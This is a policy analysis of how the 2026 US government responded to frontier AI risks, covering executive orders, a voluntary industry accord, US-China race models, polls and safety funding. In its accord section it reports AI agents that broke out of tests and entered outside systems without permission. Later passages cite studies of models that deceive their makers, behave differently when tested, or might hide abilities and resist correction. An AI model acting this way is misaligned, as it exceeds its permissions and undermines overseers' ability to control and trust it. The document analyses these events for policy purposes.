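The trade groups NetChoice and TechNet praised the plan. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also supported it, but he worried that a future president could easily undo much of it and wanted Congress to act. A future president could just as easily undo the parts that safety advocates liked.

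## Whether the security argument changed federal policy

The AI Action Plan let companies release new models without showing them to the government first. In 2026 the Trump administration began asking to see models before release, and by December it had persuaded six companies to hire outside auditors. It had returned to parts of the Biden-era AI oversight it came to office to undo, and it gave national security as the reason. Advocates had spent more than a year presenting safety as a security issue, and this reversal is their best evidence that the approach works. But the administration had several reasons to change course in 2026.

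### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user asked it to. Anthropic gave access only to trusted partners. OpenAI soon showed its own select group a model with similar abilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called financial executives to an urgent meeting about what Mythos could do to their industry.

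In early May CAISI, the government's testing centre, announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate some models before release. Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Since the agreements were only days old, CAISI must have done most of that testing before them. It did so on a small budget. In January Congress had approved up to $10 million to expand CAISI, far less than Watney, Coefficient Giving's policy chief, thinks it needs. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, also considered CAISI underfunded.

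For a few weeks the White House seemed ready to go much further and, in effect, require a licence for future models. Kevin Hassett, director of its National Economic Council, said on 6 May that officials were studying an order under which these models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug".

The order officials drafted was milder, but Trump still cancelled it on 21 May, the day he was due to sign it in front of AI executives. He said it could have hurt American competitiveness. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful model before other trusted partners received it. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, allows up to 30 days.

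The signed order requires federal agencies, but not AI companies, to act. The government's cybersecurity agency must issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. The Treasury must create a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches. A group of agencies also had 60 days to design a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and decide which scores would make a model a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then choose whether to offer the government its 30 days.

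Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits the shorter window to David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who still advised him from outside the White House. Sacks also pushed for a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The clause stops agencies from treating the order as permission to create a licence, but Congress or a later president could still create one.

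The order gives CAISI no role, although CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. While the White House was working on the text, CAISI had to take down its announcement of the new testing agreements, according to a source in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is in the group that designs the classified test, and the final text added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials who must be consulted. CAISI's staff may therefore do some of the work without being named in the order.

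Three days later Trump signed a national security memorandum telling military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It requires them to test their systems and ensure that these are what the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls "robust, steerable, controllable". They must also help guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

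The memorandum lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies. This provision came out of a dispute unrelated to Mythos. In February, Anthropic had insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk".

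Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts the memorandum as a cautious step because of its testing requirements and its ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" of citizens. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), thinks it pays lip service to civil liberties. EPIC is more convincing on surveillance, since a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to the law. The testing requirements are more substantial, but they protect the government from systems that fail and would not stop it from misusing a reliable one.

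### An accord and its deadlines

Over the summer, the AI companies disclosed incidents in which their models had broken into computer systems during tests. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was the most prominent. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta also disclosed an incident.

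On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new name for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to ensure that it doesn't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
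2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to oversee all of this.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse, though the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord's supporters disagreed about how much it had settled. Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start", while Sacks, Trump's adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks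 to Trump.

In early October Trump created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force is also meant to prevent "overregulation", according to an AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

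The White House's AI task force first met on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for its work that will end in February 2027. The members asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). They also assigned Emil Michael, a vice chair, to set up incident reporting, Hashim and Irwin reported.

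The task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first dates on 3 December. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that nobody set a deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also choose their own auditors and are writing the standards together. The Great American AI Act would have required them to use auditors licensed by CAISI.

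| 2026 | Measure | What the government must do | What companies may choose to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI's testing agreements | Nothing new | Offer models for testing before release |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Strengthen federal cyber defences, run a clearinghouse for software flaws, design a classified test | Give the government up to 30 days with the most capable models |
| 5 June | National security memorandum | Adopt AI faster, test it and protect frontier models from foreign adversaries | Accept the government's terms or risk losing contracts |
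| 29 September | White House accord | Nothing | Adopt the four layers of control |
| 15 October | First meeting of the Super Intelligence Force | Report on risks and set up incident reporting | Not yet settled |
| 3 December | Dates for the accord | Nothing | Form a team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for controls by 31 December; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |

### How much had changed

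A company could ignore everything in the last column without breaking a federal law. Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, already considered this lack of legal obligation the main fact about the June order. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, they argue that "accelerationists", people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, still run AI policy. The leading developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. The order also gives the White House chief of staff a role in deciding which models it covers. Mehta and Williams take this as a sign that politics will matter more than expertise.

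In Mehta and Williams' account, the cancelled draft also looks less strict than most reports suggest. It was voluntary too, and they found the two texts largely similar apart from the shorter window. Axios' source credited Sacks with keeping the order voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. If both accounts are right, he was defending a feature the draft already had.

Transformer called the same order a watershed. It argued that opponents of regulation had always denied that models would become dangerous enough to matter for national security, and that once Mythos proved them wrong, any government would have to act. In its view, the accelerationists lost the argument over whether to act despite having the most sympathetic administration they could have hoped for. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who had investigated the safety movement, was now urging Congress to "address catastrophic risk".

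Transformer and CSIS measure different things. CSIS is right about what companies have to do, and events since June have confirmed its view. Federal policy at the end of 2026 is closer to the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained in 2023 than to his executive order, which required developers to report. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note, had already pointed out the continuity with those commitments in June. Illinois made outside audits compulsory before the White House had persuaded any company to undergo them voluntarily.

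Transformer has the stronger case about what the government thinks it needs to know. It expected the June order's focus on cyber risk to prove too narrow, and by October the task force was also asking about biology and control. But "inevitable" is too strong a word for the policy itself. The proposed window went from 90 days to none to 30 in under two weeks, although the models hadn't changed. Dangerous abilities may force a government to respond, but the people involved in the discussions evidently determined what form the response took.

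### What the groundwork explains

If years of work by security-minded grantees produced the turn, the texts should reflect some of their proposals, their former staff should have held some of the relevant jobs, and officials should sometimes have credited them. Policy should also have shifted somewhat before Mythos.

The memorandum's instruction to guard models and data centres from foreign adversaries is the closest match in wording. The Institute for Progress and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had both asked for stronger protection in March 2025, but so had many other people worried about Chinese spying, which makes the match weak evidence of their influence. The most distinctive part of the June order, a period when only the government and then trusted partners can use a model, follows the way Anthropic had just released Mythos.

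The evidence on staffing suggests the opposite. In April Collin Burns, from Anthropic's technical staff, became director of CAISI, but the administration dismissed him after a few days. Unnamed officials complained that nobody had told them of his appointment. His replacement, Chris Fall, had worked in the Energy Department during Trump's first term and then at MITRE, a technology research nonprofit. Burns came from a company rather than a grantee, but his dismissal suggests that a background in AI safety was a handicap. People who take junior posts, such as the Horizon fellows, could still have influenced policy, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

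Officials' own accounts also don't support the view that grantees changed federal policy. When Hassett explained why the government needed a process, he said, "Mythos is the first." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI had reason to claim some credit for his side, but he told The New York Times in February that the political mood had shifted "mostly because the capabilities are increasing". That was two months before Mythos, so Mythos alone can't explain the shift.

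CAISI is the best evidence that safety groups laid groundwork for federal policy. When officials suddenly wanted to know how a model could harm a bank, the government already had people who tested models, and companies were used to letting them do it. Safety groups had campaigned through 2025 to keep the institute open, and several had accepted its new name and narrower role to do so. But the White House's main order, which came later, did not mention CAISI, so it is hard to argue that officials acted because the institute existed.

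Many advocates, like Watney, would claim only that proposals prepared in advance shape what a government does after a shock. If so, the grantees' influence should show in the content of the June order. But Sacks won both of the recorded disputes over that content, which were about the length of the window and the ban on licensing.

Grantees could still have made a real contribution. Private briefings rarely leave a public record, and an administration that distrusts the safety movement has little reason to credit it. The evidence is consistent with grantees having kept some useful expertise and ideas available, but it doesn't show that they influenced the White House's decisions.

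### A shock, and an election

The second explanation is that Mythos would have led any government to act. If so, officials should have acted within weeks of the announcement, cited the model, and aimed their measures at what it could do, and people who had opposed oversight before should have supported them. All four happened. The timing also allows a rough comparison. Safety groups had made the security argument since early 2025, and for over a year it led to the Action Plan's research programmes and guidelines but no request for early access to models. The argument was much the same in April 2026, but the models had improved.

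The subject of each measure also suggests that officials were responding to the most recent problem. The June order covers cyber abilities because Mythos had demonstrated them. By September the companies had reported models entering systems that nobody had told them to enter, and the accord has a line about that.

This is why loss of control entered federal policy late and in a limited form. The June order covers people using a model to attack a computer network, but not a model acting against its developers' wishes. The accord does use the word "alignment", and in December the companies agreed to monitor alignment "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording might not cover a model that hid its abilities from its testers or resisted correction without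 hacking anything. The council's report on "model control" could widen the subject, but it will only be advisory. Most of the groups that wrote to the White House in March 2025 had avoided naming loss of control, but it came up in Washington anyway because of what the agents did.

It is harder to say whether the shock would have moved *any* government, because we have only one example. The US government was among the least willing to act, so its response suggests that most others would have done at least as much. But it also came close to doing nothing, since there was no order between 21 May and 2 June.

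The shock was also somewhat connected to the safety movement. Anthropic, which built Mythos, warned officials about it before criminals had anything like it. The company wants regulation and helps to fund the Public First network. If a less cautious company had built the same model and simply released it, Washington would have learned about it from the damage. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the companies have good reasons for raising alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". He considers this a reason for the government to be able to test models itself.

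The third possible explanation is public opinion before the November election. A president worried about voters would probably act publicly, on the issues that bothered them, and before they voted. The June order fits this pattern poorly. Trump signed it without the ceremony he had planned, its central test is classified, and three months later the framework for reviewing models was still confidential. Safety groups wrote to him asking for its release (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). CSIS observed that most Americans wanted stricter rules than the order contained, even if that meant somewhat less innovation.

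The accord looks much more like a political move. Trump signed it five weeks before the election, with the country's best-known technology executives present, and announced the task force a few days later. The voters who turned out in November were angry about data centres, which neither measure addresses, but a promise of safety from the companies was an easy way to respond to a general unease. Hashim and Irwin wrote in October that voters overwhelmingly wanted regulation, and described a backlash that followed the summer's incidents. If the incidents helped cause that backlash, the second and third explanations overlap, because politicians were responding to public opinion that the models' behaviour had helped create.

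The December deadlines are weak evidence against a purely electoral motive, because the White House set them a month after the election, when it could have let the accord fade. But it may have been looking ahead to a Congress that Democrats will control from January, where it could cite voluntary audits in response to proposals for compulsory ones.

### Talks with China

American officials often defend the AI race by arguing that China would never agree to slow down. Their contacts with Beijing in 2026 test part of that claim. In July, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two governments as moving apart on how the world should govern AI. At the UN in September, Trump rejected any international scheme.

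That same month, however, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents after a summit with China, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

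Two governments that both want to lead in AI can still agree to warn each other about accidents without giving up anything in the race. The Center for a New American Security had combined leadership and cooperation in its advice to the White House. Rivals can also agree to keep weapons under human control, since few generals want to hand their decisions to a machine, whatever the other side does.

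It is much less clear whether either country would accept a limit on its models' capabilities. The leading country would give up its lead, and each side would need to inspect the other's data centres to trust that it was complying. Aguirre hopes Beijing will see uncontrolled AI as a threat to its own rule. The Chinese wording in Shenzhen is compatible with that view, but equally so with a government that wants to build the world's most powerful AI and expects to control it.

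## Whether the security argument feeds a race or narrows safety work

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi discussed keeping AI under human control, but neither offered to slow down. Some critics think American safety groups share the blame, because advocates who ask for protection against China help persuade both governments that they are in a race. Others complain that these advocates neglect problems that don't sound like national security, such as biased systems or the power AI could give to a few people. The security argument could feed a race without narrowing safety work, or the reverse, because the first depends on how governments react to each other and the second on what researchers study and funders pay for.

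### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

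A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The follower will therefore stay behind as long as

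s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if its lead Δ is larger than e.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster (1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, the follower could win by cutting its safety to 0.3, but it has no reason to, because letting the leader win gives it the same payoff of 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6). If e doubles, letting the leader win is worth only 0.1 to the follower, and the leader has to halve its own safety to remove the follower's reason to cut.

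Each of these rows assumes a particular lead. If each team's capability were instead equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, doubling e from 0.4 to 0.8 would raise the average chance of disaster from about 35% to 59%.

Defenders of the security argument can argue that export controls and well-guarded model weights increase the lead (Δ), because they slow Chinese developers and stop them from copying American work. Critics can argue that describing China as an existential enemy increases hostility (e). In the model, the leader's safety depends on the ratio of lead to hostility, so a campaign that widened the lead by half but doubled the hostility would leave the leader with three-quarters of the safety it had before.

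Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's affects how safe the leader's AI is. If the US is ahead, the safety of American AI therefore depends on how much Beijing minds losing. A speech in Congress reduces safety only if it makes Beijing mind more, either directly or through the policies it leads to. Export controls are a hard case because they probably increase both the US lead (Δ) and Beijing's enmity (e), which have opposite effects on safety. Guarding model weights is an easier case for defenders of the security argument, since a company can do it without mentioning China.

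The model doesn't allow the follower to steal the leader's work, bomb its data centres or offer it a deal, or anyone outside the race to intervene or have a say in the risk. It also treats the lead and the hostility as fixed, although a government that thinks it is falling behind may well become more hostile. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) relaxes one of these assumptions by letting the less knowledgeable competitor catch up over time.

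Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams in their model are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. This finding does not directly apply to proposals for rivals to inspect each other's data centres, because those inspections would support an agreement to stop competing. The paper mentions such an agreement as a way to end the race but does not model it.

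There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on a game in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. It links unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. Neither participants' attitudes to risk nor the difference between the two risk levels the study had planned to compare explained those choices. A laboratory game is very different from government decision-making, but the result suggests that telling developers they are losing may be as harmful as telling them the rival is evil.

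### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

The two-team model omits war and espionage, which are central to the case against racing to superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). Katzke and Futerman think anyone who wants such a race must believe both that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments are rational and know this. They don't defend either belief, but argue that anyone who accepts both should oppose the race.

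Like Hendrycks and Aguirre, Katzke and Futerman think a rival might attack such a project before it could undermine nuclear deterrence. They see only three ways for the leader to avoid this:

- The rival hasn't noticed what superintelligence would mean. In that case the rival isn't racing, and the leader has no need to race either.
- The leader hides its project, which is unlikely to work with data centres that large.
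- The rival thinks it might win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Better security makes it harder for a rival to keep up by stealing the leader's work, but it also gives the rival more reason to attack. This complicates the defence of the security frame in terms of Δ, the size of the lead. In the two-team model, a bigger lead never makes the leader less safe, whereas here the same lead that gives the leader time for safety research is one a rival can't tolerate.

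If those beliefs are true, loss of control is also more likely. If AI improved gradually, other countries could catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage requires a very sudden jump in capability. Control methods that work on today's systems are least likely to keep working after such a jump. If the leading country does keep control, the few people who run the system could overpower its institutions as easily as a foreign army, so the US might lose its own democracy even if it beat an authoritarian rival.

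Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. It is often taken for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table in the paper fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.)

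If the rival holds back with probability p, a government expects 10p from restraint and 1 + p from racing, so restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine. On these numbers, inspectors would not have to be very good. But the numbers are only illustrative, and the threshold depends heavily on the prize for racing alone. If that prize were 9 instead of 2, restraint would be better only if p were above one half. If it were more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

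People who favour racing therefore need to show that winning alone would be very good. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the US could spend part of a healthy lead on safety work and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, answer that he assumes China would not attack first and that an American government would choose to spend its lead on safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. That judgment is slightly harsh, since Trump had just signed an accord that mentions alignment, though the accord is voluntary.

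*The Manhattan Trap* also contains a good example for the other side. Suppose the US is about to build superintelligence and is 90% sure it can control it, but thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't, an outcome it considers as bad as extinction. Katzke and Futerman accept that a government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. It would hold back only if it could bring the 20% estimate below 10%, and by then it might have little time to do so.

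The better reply is that this administration mostly doesn't share the belief about decisive advantage. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. An argument against racing to superintelligence barely applies to a race to sell chips. Katzke and Futerman themselves accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Some governments also would not see the danger in time to start a war over it. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive attack less likely but careless development more likely.

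Later theorists have found that neither outcome is inevitable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two firms that can each pause, race or choose any speed in between, while safety research advances at a steady rate. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes the cautious outcome easier to sustain but never rules out the race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including FLI's Anthony Aguirre, argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

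If expectations matter this much, a widespread belief that the other side is racing could help start a race. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a more pessimistic model and concludes that when governments see coming second as an infinite loss, they drop their safeguards however large the catastrophe might be.

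### Who promotes the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks the race with China is largely an American invention. One of his articles is headlined *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. He has written elsewhere, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

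He and three co-authors traced how technology companies used the story, and one of the four described the findings in Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese firms get ahead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the AI Action Plan, and did so in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules.

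China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The latest five-year plan mentions general AI only as something to explore. Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

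Transformer lists the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and RAND, both funded by Open Philanthropy, among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's strategy of holding China back. Some of the officials behind the 2022 chip controls came from the same circle, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the publication had no financial reason to invent a link between safety funders and the strategy.

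The best evidence that the rhetoric does harm is about domestic rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use the threat from China to justify what it calls a "Regulation Sacrifice", and cites a 2025 hearing at which Senator Cruz was to contrast out-innovating China with European-style rules. Opponents of California's 2024 safety bill also warned that it would hand the lead to China. In these cases, though, industry and its allies used the China argument against safety measures. Advocates who used the argument to support chip controls may have made it more respectable, but Zuckerberg and Altman were using it years before the safety movement adopted a security framing in 2025.

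There is much less evidence that the security argument makes China race. Grace Werner warned in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) that us-versus-them language wins support from the American government but also gives China a reason to join in. The researcher Samm Sacks heard a possible example at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That was a single remark about a White House document, not about anything a safety group wrote.

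A serious reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that Chinese laboratories' restraint may be partly a result of the export controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains that these laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money, so betting everything on scale would make little sense. If the controls did contribute, defenders of the security frame could count the restraint as a success, and a Chinese government with plenty of chips might behave differently. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing "in public". They add that the US has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls, which is odd for a country in a life-or-death race.

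### Surveys and experiments on the China argument

If the China argument turned voters against safety rules, polls should show people giving up rules to stay ahead. They mostly show the opposite.

Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research in April 2026. When forced to choose, a majority wanted stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. A survey of 2,299 voters in March 2025 found much the same, but majorities in that survey also wanted to keep the lead and slow China down, so voters do think the competition is real. Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) reports a poll with broadly similar results, although artists with a stake in AI rules paid for the poll.

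Americans differ in how much they care about leading in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 43% considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. It was 56% among people aged 65 and over, more than twice the share among adults under 30. The survey also found that 36% thought China was ahead, while 12% thought the US was. An advocate who makes the security argument to older Republicans is therefore addressing people who already care about the race, many of whom think their country is losing it.

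Outside the US, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested preferences in seven countries by asking people to choose between packages of rules whose features varied at random. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. This design is good at showing what people want when they compare whole policies, but no participant heard an argument about a rival.

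To measure an argument's effect, researchers have to give different messages to similar people. An older American experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested messages about an arms race. Most barely changed people's preferences, but one cut agreement that the US should invest more in military AI by 27%. In a more recent pilot, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, participants who read about a national crisis caused by AI put the probability of a robust US–Chinese pause at 19%, compared with 13% among the others. The pilot had only 42 participants, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

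The most useful recent work for campaigners is less rigorous. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservatives and liberals, who used dials to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from AI company leaders had some effect on liberals but not on conservatives. In August the firm replaced those warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, and many participants then took catastrophic risk seriously. The firm also changed other parts of the script, so the story may not be the only reason.

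In focus groups, conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting chips and using them against the US. Some conservative men feared that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, which is the standard argument for racing. Yet most of these men supported a binding international agreement. This is some evidence against critics' view that any mention of China pushes people towards a race, though there were only a few groups.

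None of these studies compares support for the same measure under a safety label and a security label, or tracks whether people later back a treaty. They also concern voters, whereas in the two-team model a rival government's hostility matters most.

### Which subjects lost support

Calls for proposals, grants and publications are better evidence of what people worked on than the submissions safety groups sent the White House in March 2025. Those submissions seem to support the charge that the security argument narrowed safety work, since most did not mention loss of control and almost none suggested an agreement with China. But they show only what each group chose to tell the White House.

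Research on loss of control did not shrink. Coefficient Giving's technical grants doubled in 2025, and Rendall and colleagues cite a series of new studies of AI systems that deceive their makers or behave differently when they notice a test. They also cite an incident report from Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence that some systems knowingly break rules. The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and it kept working on loss of control after the name changed. CAISI, by contrast, was renamed and given a list of risks that omitted loss of control.

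Work on international agreements also continued, and Coefficient Giving was still inviting proposals on them in January 2026. In 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a global convention on very rapid AI progress. That year the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also published a plan that Rendall and colleagues list among proposals to restrict the most advanced AI. But advocates stopped asking this White House for a treaty, so an official who met only them in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that hardly anyone in the field wanted one.

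Research on bias lost federal support, but the security frame probably contributed little to that loss. Republicans attacked the research directly, as censorship or left-wing politics, and would have done so however safety groups described themselves. The largest AI safety funder also had not made bias research a priority before 2025. Civil rights groups have a fairer complaint that advocates who insist their own work is about weapons and spies leave others to defend the work on discrimination. Still, civil rights and safety groups fought the moratorium on state AI laws together.

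The charge is most convincing for concentration of power. An advocate who wants the US government to be stronger than its rivals can hardly warn in the same meeting that a president might use AI against Congress. In its submission, for example, FLI warned that an AI might take power from the president, whereas Katzke and Futerman worry about how the people in charge of an AI could use their power.

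The subject has not disappeared, since Watney's plans at Coefficient Giving include congressional oversight of the government's own AI. But it may never have received much funding. It was not a separate subject in Coefficient Giving's call for proposals, and without a breakdown of the funder's policy grants, outsiders can't tell whether support for such work grew or shrank after January 2025.

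## What each stance cost in money, access and political attack

The Center for AI Policy spent two years asking Congress to require companies to get a licence before building the most powerful AI systems. It closed in 2025 because it had run out of money. It may have lost funding because it asked for too much, though AI safety donors were also reluctant to fund lobbying of any kind.

### A lobbying group without donors

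The centre's model bill combined licences, tests by independent auditors, secure hardware, stricter liability and emergency powers for the government. The centre's staff knew the bill was ambitious, so each year they also promoted smaller measures. In 2025 these were whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and planning for frontier models.

The centre still had access to congressional offices. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides in two years, and in three cases an office accepted the centre's edits to a draft bill. These figures come from a former staff member, and aides give up little by taking a meeting. But they are evidence against the fear that a group with strict demands loses all access, at least in Congress.

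The former staff member gives three reasons for the lack of money. First, the centre made mistakes. It hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding members early, partly over its direction. Second, funders set a very high bar for lobbying groups, because a clumsy group can make an issue partisan or take up time that an aide might have given to a better group. Third, the field prefers research to advocacy. By the former staff member's estimate, AI governance has three to five researchers for every advocate, and the major funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts.

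Several people who know the funders said the centre's own failings explained most of its trouble, and the former staff member now gives those failings more weight. None of them thought the centre had done more harm than good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed it more than once, so at least one large funder was willing to fund strict demands.

Groups with milder demands were also looking for donors in the months after the closure. They included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which was working on chip security, and Mark Beall's AI Policy Network, which talks to Congress about national security. This is only weak evidence that the stronger demands were not the main problem, since every nonprofit says it needs money. But it fits a general shortage of money for lobbying, which the tax rules make harder to fund.

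The former staff member guesses that lobbying received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year. The true share could be several times larger, because donors often keep political gifts private. Even so, Coefficient Giving's grant to the research organisation Resolution was eight times that $20 million.

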